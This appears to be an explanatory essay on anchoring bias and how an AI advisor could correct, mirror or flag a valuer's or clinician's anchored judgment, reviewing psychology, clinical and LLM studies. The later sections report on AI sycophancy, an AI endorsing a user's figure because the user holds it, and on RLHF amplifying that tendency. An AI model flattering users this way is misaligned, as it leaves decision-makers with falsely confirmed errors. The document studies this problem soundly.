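# Should an AI advisor correct, mirror or flag a decision-maker's anchoring?

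## What is anchoring, and what can an AI advisor do about it?

Anchoring happens when an early number or hypothesis pulls a person's later judgment toward it. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with numbers, and have found it in price estimates, negotiations and court sentences.

A property valuer sees a house listed at £400,000, walks round it, writes down £390,000 and then asks an AI system to check the estimate. Recent sales of similar houses nearby point to about £350,000. Perhaps the valuer noticed something that the sales figures don't reflect, or perhaps the estimate is high mostly because of the asking price. The AI has to answer without knowing which. It can give its own figure, use the valuer's figure as the starting point for its advice, or ask a question that sends the valuer back to the evidence. Choosing sensibly among these replies requires some knowledge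 of why anchors influence estimates and how strongly.

### The two-step task and the anchoring index

Tversky and Kahneman gave the classic definition of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People often estimate by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, usually too little, so their answers are biased towards that value. To show this, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw a 10 and 45 among those who saw a 65, and paying participants for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

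Comparing with the anchor and then estimating became the standard laboratory task. The valuer has done something similar, with one large difference: a wheel of fortune carries no information about Africa, while a seller's price carries some information about a house. Strictly, anchoring is only the excess, the influence that goes beyond what the number's information value justifies. (Some researchers argue that even part of the excess is a rational way to save effort.)

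People can also create their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few terms and then adjusted the result upward by too little. A valuer who starts by quickly multiplying floor area by last year's rate creates the same kind of anchor, and an AI reading the listing would have no way to see it.

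Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, made the effect measurable. They first had a calibration group estimate a set of quantities with no anchor, then set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers. Their anchoring index is:

anchoring index = (median estimate under the high anchor − median estimate under the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

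Suppose two groups of valuers inspect the same house. One group sees an asking price of £300,000 and gives a median estimate of £330,000. The other sees £400,000 and gives £380,000. The estimates differ by £50,000 and the anchors by £100,000, so the index is 0.5. An index of 0 would mean that the asking price had no effect, and an index of 1 that the valuers gave the asking price as their estimate.

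The index for the wheel-of-fortune figures is 20 ÷ 55, or 0.36. Jacowitz and Kahneman found a mean of 0.49 over their questions. *Fooling with facts* (Yasseri and Reher, 2019) reports 0.61 for 549 players of a phone game who predicted things like flight times and share prices after unlocking a hint. Most of the hints were true and at least loosely relevant, so the 0.61 reflects both bias and reasonable use of information. The valuer's case also involves both. Players with a good record before the experiment were about as susceptible to anchoring as players with a poor one.

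The index also varies considerably between questions. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey dataset covering more than 2,000 people, includes a modern version of the African question that asks for the number of countries. Anchors of 65 and 12 produced mean estimates of 48.2 and 26.4, an index of about 0.41 using means instead of medians. In the same survey, anchors of 1,000 and 85 feet for the height of the tallest redwood produced mean estimates of 839 and 165 feet, an index of about 0.74.

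All these figures describe groups. Nobody can compute an anchoring index from one valuer's single estimate, and testing the same person repeatedly does not help. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues pooled more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that such tests do not reliably measure how susceptible a person is, so an AI cannot look up how anchorable its user is.

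### Why anchors pull, and what each explanation implies for a remedy

The oldest explanation of anchoring is insufficient adjustment. In *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) summarise it as people moving away from the anchor one value at a time until they reach one plausible enough to accept. A valuer who starts at £400,000, for example, tries £395,000, then £390,000, and stops there because it sounds possible. The valuer would have found £350,000 possible too, but never got that far. If this explanation is right, the remedy is to get people to adjust further by giving them more time, encouraging more effort or prompting them to keep going, and a well-placed question from an AI could be enough to do that.

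Another explanation, selective accessibility, is that comparing a value with the anchor brings to mind information that fits the anchor, and the later estimate rests on that information (Bahník and Strack, 2016, *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*). When the valuer wonders whether the house could be worth £400,000, the new kitchen and the quiet street come to mind, but the damp in the back bedroom does not. Extra time would help little, because the valuer would spend it considering the same favourable facts. The valuer needs evidence on the other side, either from searching for reasons why the anchor may be wrong (a method known as consider-the-opposite) or from an AI that lays out the comparable sales.

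Support for this theory has weakened over the past decade. FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one failed attempt to repeat that study, by Harris and colleagues in 2019. The remedy may still work even if the theory is wrong, because contrary evidence gives the decision-maker relevant information, which can improve an estimate.

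A third possibility is that people take the anchor as a hint, presuming that someone showed them the number for a reason. Consistent with this, Yasseri and Reher replaced the factual hint in 12 questions with an invented prediction from a member of the game's team ("Sally", in one case), and players' answers moved further than they did after true facts. If the valuer treats the asking price as the opinion of somebody who knows the house, the remedy is to explain where the price came from, for example, that the seller needs £380,000 to buy the next place and added a margin for haggling. This account should also worry designers of AI advisors, since people may take a figure as a hint because it is labelled as coming from an AI.

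Two newer proposals about anchoring suggest different replies. Scale distortion, which Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons also describe, holds that an anchor changes how big other numbers feel, so a middling number seems large after a small one. The pull should then weaken when the anchor and the answer use different units, which would be a reason to have the valuer work in price per square metre before returning to the total. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* (Lee and Morewedge, 2021) separates the bias itself from the vagueness of the judgment it acts on. In 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults, anchoring effects grew as the quantities grew, because people's sense of a plausible range widens with size. The remedy would be to narrow that range. Six good comparable sales, for example, leave less room for an anchor to shift the valuation, whatever the underlying bias.

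### The 2025 test of adjustment

If people adjust their estimates away from an anchor gradually, giving them less time should leave those estimates closer to it. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested that prediction in four studies with 898 people, with the hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance.

In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing hints of double or half the true length. Estimates averaged 1,567 km longer for rivers with high anchors than for those with low ones. A two-minute limit cut the median time spent by more than half, but the gap was 1,629 km with the limit and 1,507 km without it, a difference well within chance. In another study, 368 people answered classic questions such as the top speed of a house cat, some of them with seven seconds per item. Anchoring was also strong in this study,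 and the time limit made no difference.

The remaining two studies are less useful for learning what strengthens anchoring, because anchoring did not appear in either. When 290 people marked distances between European cities on a visual scale, they overshot, so high anchors went with lower estimates. When 60 people chose between two possible counts of a letter on a screen, the anchors had no detectable effect. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from the studies of rivers and house cats. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09).

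Röseler and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence of one-directional adjustment and that psychologists should discard the current version of the model. Their test was indirect because they did not observe the adjustment itself. They acknowledge that the model could still hold if hurried people take the same steps faster instead of stopping sooner. They propose instead that people adjust away from the anchor and then partly back.

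Other evidence fits the old model better. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found that anchoring grew under cognitive load (a second task that occupies the mind), and its overall results fitted adjustment and noise better than selective accessibility. But Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2022), in *Replicating Epley and Gilovich*, ran three replications of seminal anchoring studies with 657 people and found that load did not strengthen the effect. The mechanism is unsettled, so it would be risky to design an AI advisor around any single theory.

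Another ten minutes alone with the file will probably not reduce the influence of the £400,000 anchor on the valuer unless the valuer learns something new. Extra time may help more with rejecting a wrong answer from an AI. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of people who diagnose their own symptoms with AI help, cites an earlier experiment in which participants given 25 seconds disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than those given 10.

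### How large the effect is

The broadest estimate comes from Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*. They gathered 2,601 effect sizes, 1,280 of which compare a high anchor with a low one, and found an average Hedges' g of 0.825, with a 95% interval from 0.765 to 0.884. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' means in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. If estimates follow a bell curve, a g of 0.825 means that about 80% of the people who saw the high anchor give a higher estimate than the average person who saw the low one. That is a large effect by the usual standards of psychology, and it stayed large after Schley and Weingarten adjusted for the extensive publication bias they found in the literature.

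The average effect, g = 0.825, is a poor forecast for any particular office or courtroom because results varied so much between studies. The heterogeneity statistic, I², was 93.73%, which means that nearly all the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling luck. The effect shrank, sometimes to nothing, when the anchor was a random number, when it came from a different dimension than the answer (a weight before a price, say), and when people saw it only incidentally, without being asked to compare it with anything. The evidence is weakest for incidental anchors. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a post on a replication blog, concludes that the effect does not hold up and cites work by Shanks and colleagues that agrees. Incentives and deliberate debiasing were also associated with smaller effects, as was knowledge of the subject in *50 Years of Anchoring*,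 the preprint of the meta-analysis.

A meta-analysis compares studies that differ in many ways at once, so its list of conditions is only suggestive. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* varied the conditions experimentally and confirmed only some of them. Debiasing and less informative anchors weakened anchoring, while more extreme anchors strengthened it. People who felt they knew the subject were less anchored. Incentives had little or no effect, a result that agrees with Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 finding and deserves more trust than the correlation across studies.

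By those conditions, the valuer is vulnerable to anchoring, because an asking price is in the same unit as the answer, concerns the same house, is plausible, and comes from a party who knows the property. Professional knowledge should help somewhat, but it does not make valuers immune. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues count experts' house-price estimates among the judgments that anchors have biased. *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness* (2023) notes that recent studies have cast doubt on how robust anchoring is when people say what a good is worth to them. But a valuer estimates a market price, which is closer to the river task, where the effect is robust.

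### Three replies to the valuer

An AI *corrects* when it reaches a different answer from the person's independently and gives that answer with reasons. To the valuer it might write: "Six comparable sales since March put this house at about £350,000. Nothing in the survey accounts for the extra £40,000." This provides the new evidence that, according to most of the theories, the valuer needs. It also gives the valuer a second number, and every explanation of why £400,000 influences the valuer applies to £350,000 as well. If the AI has misread the sales, the valuer may become anchored to its mistaken figure instead.

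An AI *mirrors* when it adopts the person's starting value or hypothesis and bases its advice on it. It might reply, "£390,000 looks sound. It sits £10,000 under the asking price, which is a fair allowance for the dated bathroom." The arithmetic is fine and the bathroom may well be dated, but the AI has not examined the starting value. Mirroring can be deliberate, as when a firm commissions a tool to refine its valuers' figures and leave the judgment to them. When it is a fault, a common cause is sycophancy, the tendency of an AI to agree with what the user already believes.

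Mirroring can do harm even when it leaves the estimate unchanged. *What's the Difference?* describes experiments on numerical advice in which advice close to a person's first estimate acted as social validation and raised their confidence. This effect shrank and eventually vanished as the advice moved further from the estimate. So the valuer who hears that £390,000 looks sound may keep the same number and become more confident in it. The paper predicts that people whose estimates are contradicted will revise more, deliberate longer and gain less confidence.

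To *flag* is to point out possible anchoring, or to ask a question that prompts a check, without giving an answer. For example, the AI might say, "You saw the asking price before you settled on a figure. What would the recent sales alone have led you to?" The valuer still has to do the work and make the whole judgment. A question that contains the AI's own number, such as "Are you sure it isn't nearer £350,000?", works as a correction without reasons.

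An AI can agree with a valuer without mirroring them. If it works through the sales without regard to the valuer's figure and also arrives at £390,000, its answer is independent. It can also restate the valuer's reasoning without adopting it, as in "You began at the asking price, took off £10,000 for the bathroom, and made no other changes." A valuer who reads this may notice for the first time that they started from the seller's number, so a plain restatement can be a fairly good flag. One way to test for mirroring is to give the AI the same house and sales but a different figure from the valuer. If its advice moves up or down only because the valuer's figure did, the AI is mirroring, even if its reply sounds independent.

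An AI could also combine these strategies. It could flag first, wait while the valuer writes down a figure from the sales alone, and only then show its own £350,000 with the reasons. It could correct the number but keep the valuer's method, subtracting the same £10,000 for the bathroom from a starting value based on the sales. A firm might want a flag on routine valuations and a full correction once the gap passes a threshold of, say, 10%. That would be £39,000 in this case, which the gap would just exceed.

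## Can an AI tell an anchored judgment from a well-informed one?

Before choosing a reply, the AI has to work out whether anything is wrong with the valuer's £390,000. The figure is close to the asking price, but that alone does not show bias, because an asking price carries some information about value.

When two estimates are unbiased and their errors are unrelated, the best combination weights each one by the inverse of its squared typical error. Suppose a valuer sees an asking price of £400,000 and values the house at £390,000. If comparable sales point to £350,000 and typically miss by £20,000, while local asking prices typically miss by £40,000, the sales get four times the weight of the asking price. The best estimate is then £360,000, so the valuer's figure is £30,000 too high. But if the sales are few and old and typically miss by £40,000, while local asking prices miss by only £20,000,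 the asking price gets four times the weight and the best estimate is £390,000, exactly what the valuer wrote. An AI that sees only the asking price and the valuer's estimate cannot tell these situations apart.

### What emergency doctors did with a triage note

Hospital records partly solve this problem because they eventually show who was ill. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, examined 108,019 visits by heart failure patients who arrived short of breath at US Veterans Affairs emergency departments between 2011 and 2018. Heart failure often causes breathlessness, but so does a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that doctors need to find quickly.

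Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse entered a short reason for the visit. About 4% of these notes mentioned heart failure. Ly and colleagues compared those visits with the rest. They adjusted for age, medical history and several risk factors for clots, and in effect compared visits handled by the same doctor.

| Adjusted outcome | Note named heart failure | Note did not |
|---|---|---|
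| Had a test for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average wait for that test, among those who had one | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Had a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Lung clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Lung clot diagnosed within 30 days of the visit | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Doctors tested about a third fewer patients for clots when the nurse's note mentioned heart failure. That alone would not be evidence of bias, because the nurse may have noticed swollen legs or recognised a patient who comes in with the same trouble every winter. If such patients had fewer clots, doctors would be right to test them less.

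The case for anchoring rests on the 30-day figures. Patients whose notes mentioned heart failure turned out to have clots about as often as everyone else, so the mention gave doctors no good reason to test them less. Doctors also found these patients' clots later. Going by the diagnosis rates, emergency doctors caught about one in fifteen of the eventual clots when the note mentioned heart failure, and roughly one in five when it didn't.

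The 95% interval for the difference in risk runs from 0.23 percentage points lower to 0.36 higher for the labelled patients, so their risk could have been a fifth lower. That would justify some reduction in testing, though probably not a reduction of a third.

Nurses also did not assign the label at random. JournalFeed, which summarises medical research for clinicians, notes that 43.6% of the labelled patients had earlier admissions for worsening heart failure, against 25.5% of the others, and that some of the "clot tests" have other uses. Ly and colleagues themselves suggest that patients may have told both the nurse and the doctor that their heart failure was getting worse, in which case the doctor was responding to the patient and not to the note. The 30-day count also depends on the clot having been there on arrival. People with severe heart failure are often admitted to hospital, where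 new clots can form, and those clots could hide a lower rate on arrival.

Aberegg and Graham, commenting on the study in the same journal, made the more basic point that earlier research on anchoring had focused on numbers, whereas "heart failure" is a category. The point has some force, because a diagnosis has no scale along which a doctor could adjust too little. Ly and Song (2023), in *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, accepted it and agreed that controlled experiments would be useful, but replied that, without such experiments, their study was still among the first to support the idea of anchoring in a clinical setting.

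One small randomised trial suggests that a wrong initial diagnosis can mislead physicians. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, 44 physicians worked through a simulated case, and 23 of them were first given a wrong diagnosis of pulmonary embolism. Of those 23, 15 reached the correct diagnosis and six diagnosed pulmonary embolism. In the control group, 20 of 21 reached the correct diagnosis. The researchers stopped the trial early because the difference had crossed a preset boundary, and early stopping tends to exaggerate effects. They also knew the initial diagnosis was wrong because they had supplied it, whereas an AI advising on a live patient would not have that knowledge.

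### When an anchored estimate is a reasonable one

Suppose the AI could establish that £390,000 is too high. It still wouldn't follow that the valuer had reasoned badly. Lieder and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, start from the fact that thinking takes time. In their model a person begins at an anchor and improves the estimate step by step, choosing the number of steps that minimises this sum:

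expected cost = cost of the remaining error + cost of the time spent

Early steps remove a lot of error and later ones remove less, so at some point the next step isn't worth taking. Stopping there leaves the estimate biased towards the anchor.

Suppose the valuer's estimate starts £40,000 too high and each ten minutes of work halves the remaining error. Every £1 of error costs the client 1p on average, and ten minutes of the valuer's time costs £60. The first ten minutes save £200 and the next ten save £100. Another ten would save £50, less than the £60 they cost, so the valuer sensibly stops with the estimate still £10,000 too high.

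Starting from the anchor can also be sensible. Lieder and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat a number in a question as a hint, because in everyday life people usually ask about relevant numbers.

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) tested the model in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* by penalizing people for time and for mistakes. Participants predicted when a commuter would get on a bus, after studying the timetable and ten earlier departures. When they lost points for every second they took, they moved 31.0% of the way from their apparent starting point to the correct answer, compared with 50.7% when there was no time penalty. Penalties for error raised the figure from 31.6% to 50.1%. In a second experiment, the researchers supplied the anchors, and people again adjusted less when time was penalized and more when errors were.

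The first experiment had only 24 usable participants, and the researchers had to infer their starting points from their answers. In the much larger studies of river lengths and house cats, time limits made no difference to anchoring, so the step-by-step part of the model is in doubt. But the argument about the time and effort of estimating doesn't really depend on that part, since any way of estimating has to stop at some point.

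It does affect how an AI should word a flag, because calling this valuer irrational would be a mistake. But if the AI can find and adjust six comparable sales in a few seconds, a check that was not worth £60 of the valuer's time becomes worth doing.

### Anchoring or confirmation bias?

Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for a hypothesis one already holds, can also make a judgment lean too far towards early information, even without anchoring. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue that experiments with written patient cases often cannot separate the two.

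Martínez and Martínez give the example of an experiment by Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues in which a patient's own suggestion of a serious diagnosis swayed physicians. They accept this result but object that nobody recorded what the physicians suspected beforehand. The suggestion may have shifted a first impression, which would be anchoring, or it may have planted a hypothesis that the physicians then tried to confirm.

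A proposed experiment would vary two things independently. Some physicians would get a meaningless cue, such as being told that this is their 47th patient today, and others would get a suggested diagnosis. Some would write down their hypotheses before the cue and others afterwards. Researchers would also track which tests the physicians order. A physician who mostly orders tests that could support the suggested diagnosis, and neglects tests that could rule out the alternatives, is showing confirmation bias.

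By that standard, the emergency-department results look at least partly like confirmation bias. When the note named heart failure, doctors ordered more blood tests for heart failure and fewer tests for clots. An AI connected to the hospital's ordering system could detect this pattern in time for doctors to order the missing test.

Martínez and Martínez think the distinction matters because the remedies differ. They suggest treating anchoring with a delay, another reference point or several starting hypotheses, and confirmation bias with a deliberate search for contrary evidence. The remedies probably aren't this separate, since consider-the-opposite, which they assign to confirmation bias, is also a standard remedy for anchoring. An AI that lays out the evidence against the leading diagnosis would be useful in either case.

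Some anchors improve judgment. Clinicians tend to neglect how common a disease is, and starting from its prevalence makes their probability estimates more accurate. An AI that objected whenever an early number strongly influenced a judgment would discourage this good habit.

### Why a user's track record helps so little

If a single judgment is ambiguous, an AI might try to learn over time which of its users are prone to anchoring. This would work only if people who are strongly anchored on one question also tend to be strongly anchored on others. Röseler and colleagues checked this in 41 studies from their pooled data, covering 9,825 people. The average correlation between a person's anchoring scores on different questions was about 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Researchers would like at least 0.3. In the few studies where people's scores were consistent, they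 mostly reflected a general tendency to give high or low numbers.

Asking more questions can sometimes make up for a weak correlation between them. By the standard formula, 17 questions that correlate at 0.13 should give a total score with a reliability of about 0.7, which is usually acceptable. *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores* (Weber and Röseler, 2025) reports a test with 17 usable questions, in which 78 people estimated things like the weight of a polar bear and the sugar in a bottle of cola. The anchors worked on 14 of the questions, even though the researchers had explained anchoring to participants and asked them to resist it. Yet the reliability of people's individual scores was zero under three scoring methods and 0.15 under the best one.

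Röseler and colleagues leave open two possibilities: people may all be about equally susceptible to anchoring, or their susceptibility may change from one moment to the next. In either case, a firm that told its AI to scrutinise only the "anchor-prone" valuers would be picking them almost at random.

None of the pooled data came from experts, so some professionals might still be consistently more prone to anchoring than others. Seniority does not look like a good proxy for this. In *Expertise and Anchoring Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Liaw, Welsh and colleagues found anchoring among 124 medical providers and trainees, from students to practising physicians, and the effect did not vary significantly with level of training.

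An AI can reliably measure how far a user tends to move towards advice after giving a first estimate, but this movement alone doesn't show whether the user is anchored. A property valuer who barely moves may be stuck on the asking price, or may know the street better than the AI does.

### Finding anchors in a run of decisions

A long sequence of decisions gives an AI more evidence to use. In *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022) studied 26,174 decisions by 117 reviewers of applications to a graduate programme at a large US university. The anchors were the reviewers' own recent decisions. For example, an average applicant may look strong after a string of weak ones.

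To detect anchoring, Echterhoff and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the admissions committee's final decisions from 305 features of each applicant, such as grades. The classifier was not given the order in which reviewers read the files, so that order could not affect its predictions. They compared these predictions with the reviewers' decisions. The longer it had been since a reviewer's last acceptance, the less clearly the predictions supported the reviewer's next decision, and errors became more likely after more than 15 rejections in a row.

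Other things could produce that pattern. Reviewers read the files in any order they liked, and a strict reviewer or a batch of weak applications also makes for long gaps between acceptances. The paper's measure of bias, the correlation between the length of the gap and the next decision, has the same weakness. It came out at −0.25, which, read literally, means that a long run of rejections tended to be followed by another rejection. Strictness would produce that result, whereas an average applicant who looked strong after several weak ones would be more likely to be accepted.

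Echterhoff and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which adjusted decisions after reviewers had made them. It used the number of decisions since the last acceptance to estimate the probability that a reviewer was anchored, then made a random draw with that probability. If the draw came up positive, the classifier could overrule a rejection but not an acceptance. Agreement with the committee rose by about 2%, with all of the gain among applicants the committee admitted, and the correlation changed only from −0.25 to −0.24.

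Even that gain is hard to attribute to detecting anchoring. The classifier matched the committee's decisions about 98% of the time, much more often than the reviewers did, so replacing their answers with its own would raise agreement even if nobody were anchored. The committee's decisions are also an imperfect standard of truth because the committee drew on the reviewers' recommendations.

The other remedy changed the order of the items before anyone judged them. A neural network estimated the decision-maker's state from earlier decisions, and a second program chose what to show next. Because a live experiment on real applicants would have been ethically questionable, Echterhoff and colleagues tested this on crowd workers, who read product reviews and said whether each product interested them. The researchers compared these answers with the star ratings from the people who wrote the reviews.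 Agreement rose by about 7% compared with a random order, while simply alternating strong and weak items gained 3%. Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgment, because a worker can reasonably have no interest in a book that someone else gave five stars.

Reordering is attractive because the AI neither supplies an answer nor suggests that anyone is biased. But it suits work that comes in batches, and the valuer has only one house. The closest equivalent would be to show the valuer the sales before the asking price. Ly and colleagues similarly suggest that emergency departments could give doctors the patient's symptoms instead of a diagnosis.

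### How often a flag would be wrong

The estimated probability of anchoring could also trigger a second look, as Echterhoff and colleagues suggest, which would leave the decision with people. Any such detector will also flag some sound judgments, and more of them than one might expect from the numbers.

Take 1,000 valuations, 200 of them anchored. Suppose an AI catches 80% of the anchored ones and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones. It raises 160 correct flags (80% of 200) and 160 false ones (20% of 800), so half of all its flags are wrong. Another 40 anchored valuations get through without a flag. In general:

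share of flags that are right = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of judgments that are anchored, c is the share of anchored judgments that the AI catches, and f is the share of sound judgments that it flags by mistake. If only 5% of valuations were anchored, about 17% of the same detector's flags would be correct. With 20% anchored, catching them all would raise the share of correct flags only from 50% to 56%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5% would raise it to 80%. A designer who wants valuers to take flags seriously should therefore reduce false alarms first.

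These inputs are invented. Real ones are hard to come by, because measuring them requires knowing which judgments were anchored in the first place.

When an AI wrongly suspects anchoring, the harm depends on what it says next. If it asks "What would the recent sales alone have led you to?", a valuer whose estimate is sound can answer in a minute or so and carry on. If it says outright that the estimate is anchored, as at least one chatbot has wrongly said of a user's choice, the valuer may learn to ignore the next flag. If it gives a wrong figure, it could make a good estimate worse.

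### What the AI can observe

Much of the useful evidence is about how the judgment was formed, and ordinary logs contain some of it. Valuation software can record whether the valuer opened the listing before the sales data, and a hospital system can show that the triage note came before the examination. If the anchor came first, it could have influenced the judgment, but the order doesn't prove that it did.

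An AI has better evidence of anchoring when the number is irrelevant. When researchers had legal professionals roll dice before choosing a sentence, they could be sure that any influence from the roll was excessive, because the dice had nothing to do with the crime. An AI will occasionally come across a similarly irrelevant number, such as one left over from another client's file. If the valuer's estimate seems to follow it, the AI can point out where the number came from.

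With repeated cases, a firm could run an experiment in which its software hides the asking price on a random half of valuations until the valuer has written down a figure. With enough houses, any systematic difference between the first figures in the two halves would come from seeing the asking price, and later sale prices would show whether seeing it made valuers more or less accurate. This would measure anchoring in the firm as a whole. For the houses with a hidden price, the AI would also have each valuer's estimate from before they saw it, the baseline that Martínez and Martínez found missing in the study of physicians. It could then point out how far the valuer moved after seeing the price.

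Without that record, the AI cannot know what the valuer would have written if the listing had shown no price. It also cannot see anchors the valuer came up with or evidence that never reached the file. If the owners converted the loft after the last survey and the valuer has seen it, £390,000 may be right and the AI's £350,000 wrong. To find out, the AI would have to ask what the valuer saw.

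## What happens when the AI adopts the decision-maker's starting point?

An AI that neither asks what the valuer saw nor works through the sales will tend to build on the figure the valuer typed in. It may agree with the £390,000 out of sycophancy, because that is the user's opinion. Or it may itself be anchored, because numbers and labels in a prompt can shift a language model's answer even when they are nobody's opinion.

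A firm could tell these causes apart by giving the AI the same house and sales several times and changing only where the £390,000 comes from. If the AI's estimate rises when the valuer presents the figure as their own, but not when it is left over from another client's file, the cause is sycophancy. If the estimate rises equally in both cases, the AI is anchored. The cause matters because training an AI to disagree more readily won't stop a stray number from affecting its estimate, and removing stray numbers won't stop it from giving in when the valuer argues.

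### How training on human approval can teach agreement

Developers often refine language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies and choose the one they prefer, a reward model learns to predict those choices, and further training pushes the AI towards replies that the reward model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes an AI more sycophantic. In their idealised version of the training:

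new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is how strongly training pushes the AI towards replies with higher reward. Suppose an AI starts out endorsing the valuer's £390,000 in 30% of its replies and correcting it in the rest, and that human raters prefer the endorsement 60% of the time. In the usual model of such choices, endorsements then earn a reward about 0.4 higher than corrections. With β at 1, the share of endorsements rises from 30% to 39%. With β at 5, it reaches 76%, even though the raters' preference is modest. If the AI had been sure enough of the sales to endorse the figure in only 1% of its replies, the same training would raise that share to about 7%. The risk that training leads the AI to adopt the valuer's figure is therefore greatest where the AI was unsure to begin with.

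Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. To measure how often reward models score agreement higher, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of many replies increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others, so optimising for approval can also make an AI more likely to correct people.

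In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker tilt towards agreement in the human choices themselves. They graded how agreeable the replies were in three large collections of human comparisons. Ties were the most common result, but the preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. For false moral claims, raters favoured validation by 23 points in one collection and slightly disfavoured it in another.

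These results are compatible, since Shapira and colleagues looked only at false beliefs, whereas users in the human comparisons were often right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that an AI trained on agreement that was mostly deserved could still learn that agreeing earns reward whether or not the user is right.

Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question also raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. An AI office assistant that stores a valuer's past opinions would have much the same information.

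### Numbers that sway the AI itself

In 2024, Lou and Sun reported anchoring in GPT-4 and Gemini. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the anchor fully removed it. Newer models still anchor, though the size of the effect varies a lot.

The cleanest test of anchoring uses an obviously irrelevant number. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. They told it the total of two dice, then asked it to sentence a shoplifter on a scale from three to nine months. The average sentence was 6.25 months after a total of 3 and 6.55 months after a total of 9, a difference of 0.30 months. In the study of legal professionals that inspired the test, the same two totals produced a difference of 2.53 months. The anchoring index, calculated from means, was about 0.05 for Jev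 and 0.42 for the professionals. Jev was much less anchored, although its fixed scale may have limited how far the sentence could move.

More reasoning doesn't seem to reduce anchoring. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models management scenarios with and without an irrelevant number. All seven models' answers shifted towards the number, by an average of 16% of the length of the answer scale, and anchoring did not fall reliably as the models reasoned for longer. Telling them to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by about a tenth, and the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). The models used at most a few thousand tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of much longer reasoning.

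A prompt that includes an earlier judgment is closer to the valuer's case. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. With these prompts, seven of the eight models graded the same texts lower, by up to 0.71 points. Nothing in the prompts showed that the scores were random, and a failing score would normally be a reason to doubt a text's quality, so some of the drop may be a sensible response to false information.

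Kapetanovic and colleagues then tried two remedies with GPT-4.1 on one of the texts. The earlier scores lowered the text's grade by 0.43 points without a remedy, 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning, and 0.46 with a warning to disregard those scores. With the warning, the grade no longer depended on whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The anchoring index compares high anchors with low ones, so it would fall from about 0.27 to zero. The warning would then appear to have eliminated anchoring, even though the text still lost almost half a point. Tests for anchoring in an AI should therefore include a condition with no anchor.

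The warning worked better when the anchor was a label. Kapetanovic and colleagues used messages that people had already classified for compliance with a company's rules. On 219 of them, a wrong earlier label cut GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not the wrong label was shown. With step-by-step reasoning, the wrong label still lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. On another 222 messages, which an older AI had misclassified, GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of the mistakes when it didn't see the old label and 11% when it did.

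RLHF is probably not the source of this weakness, so an AI trained never to flatter anyone might still drift towards £390,000. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) traced anchoring inside both base and instruction-tuned versions of small Qwen and Llama models. They found that instruction tuning changed which internal pathways mattered most.

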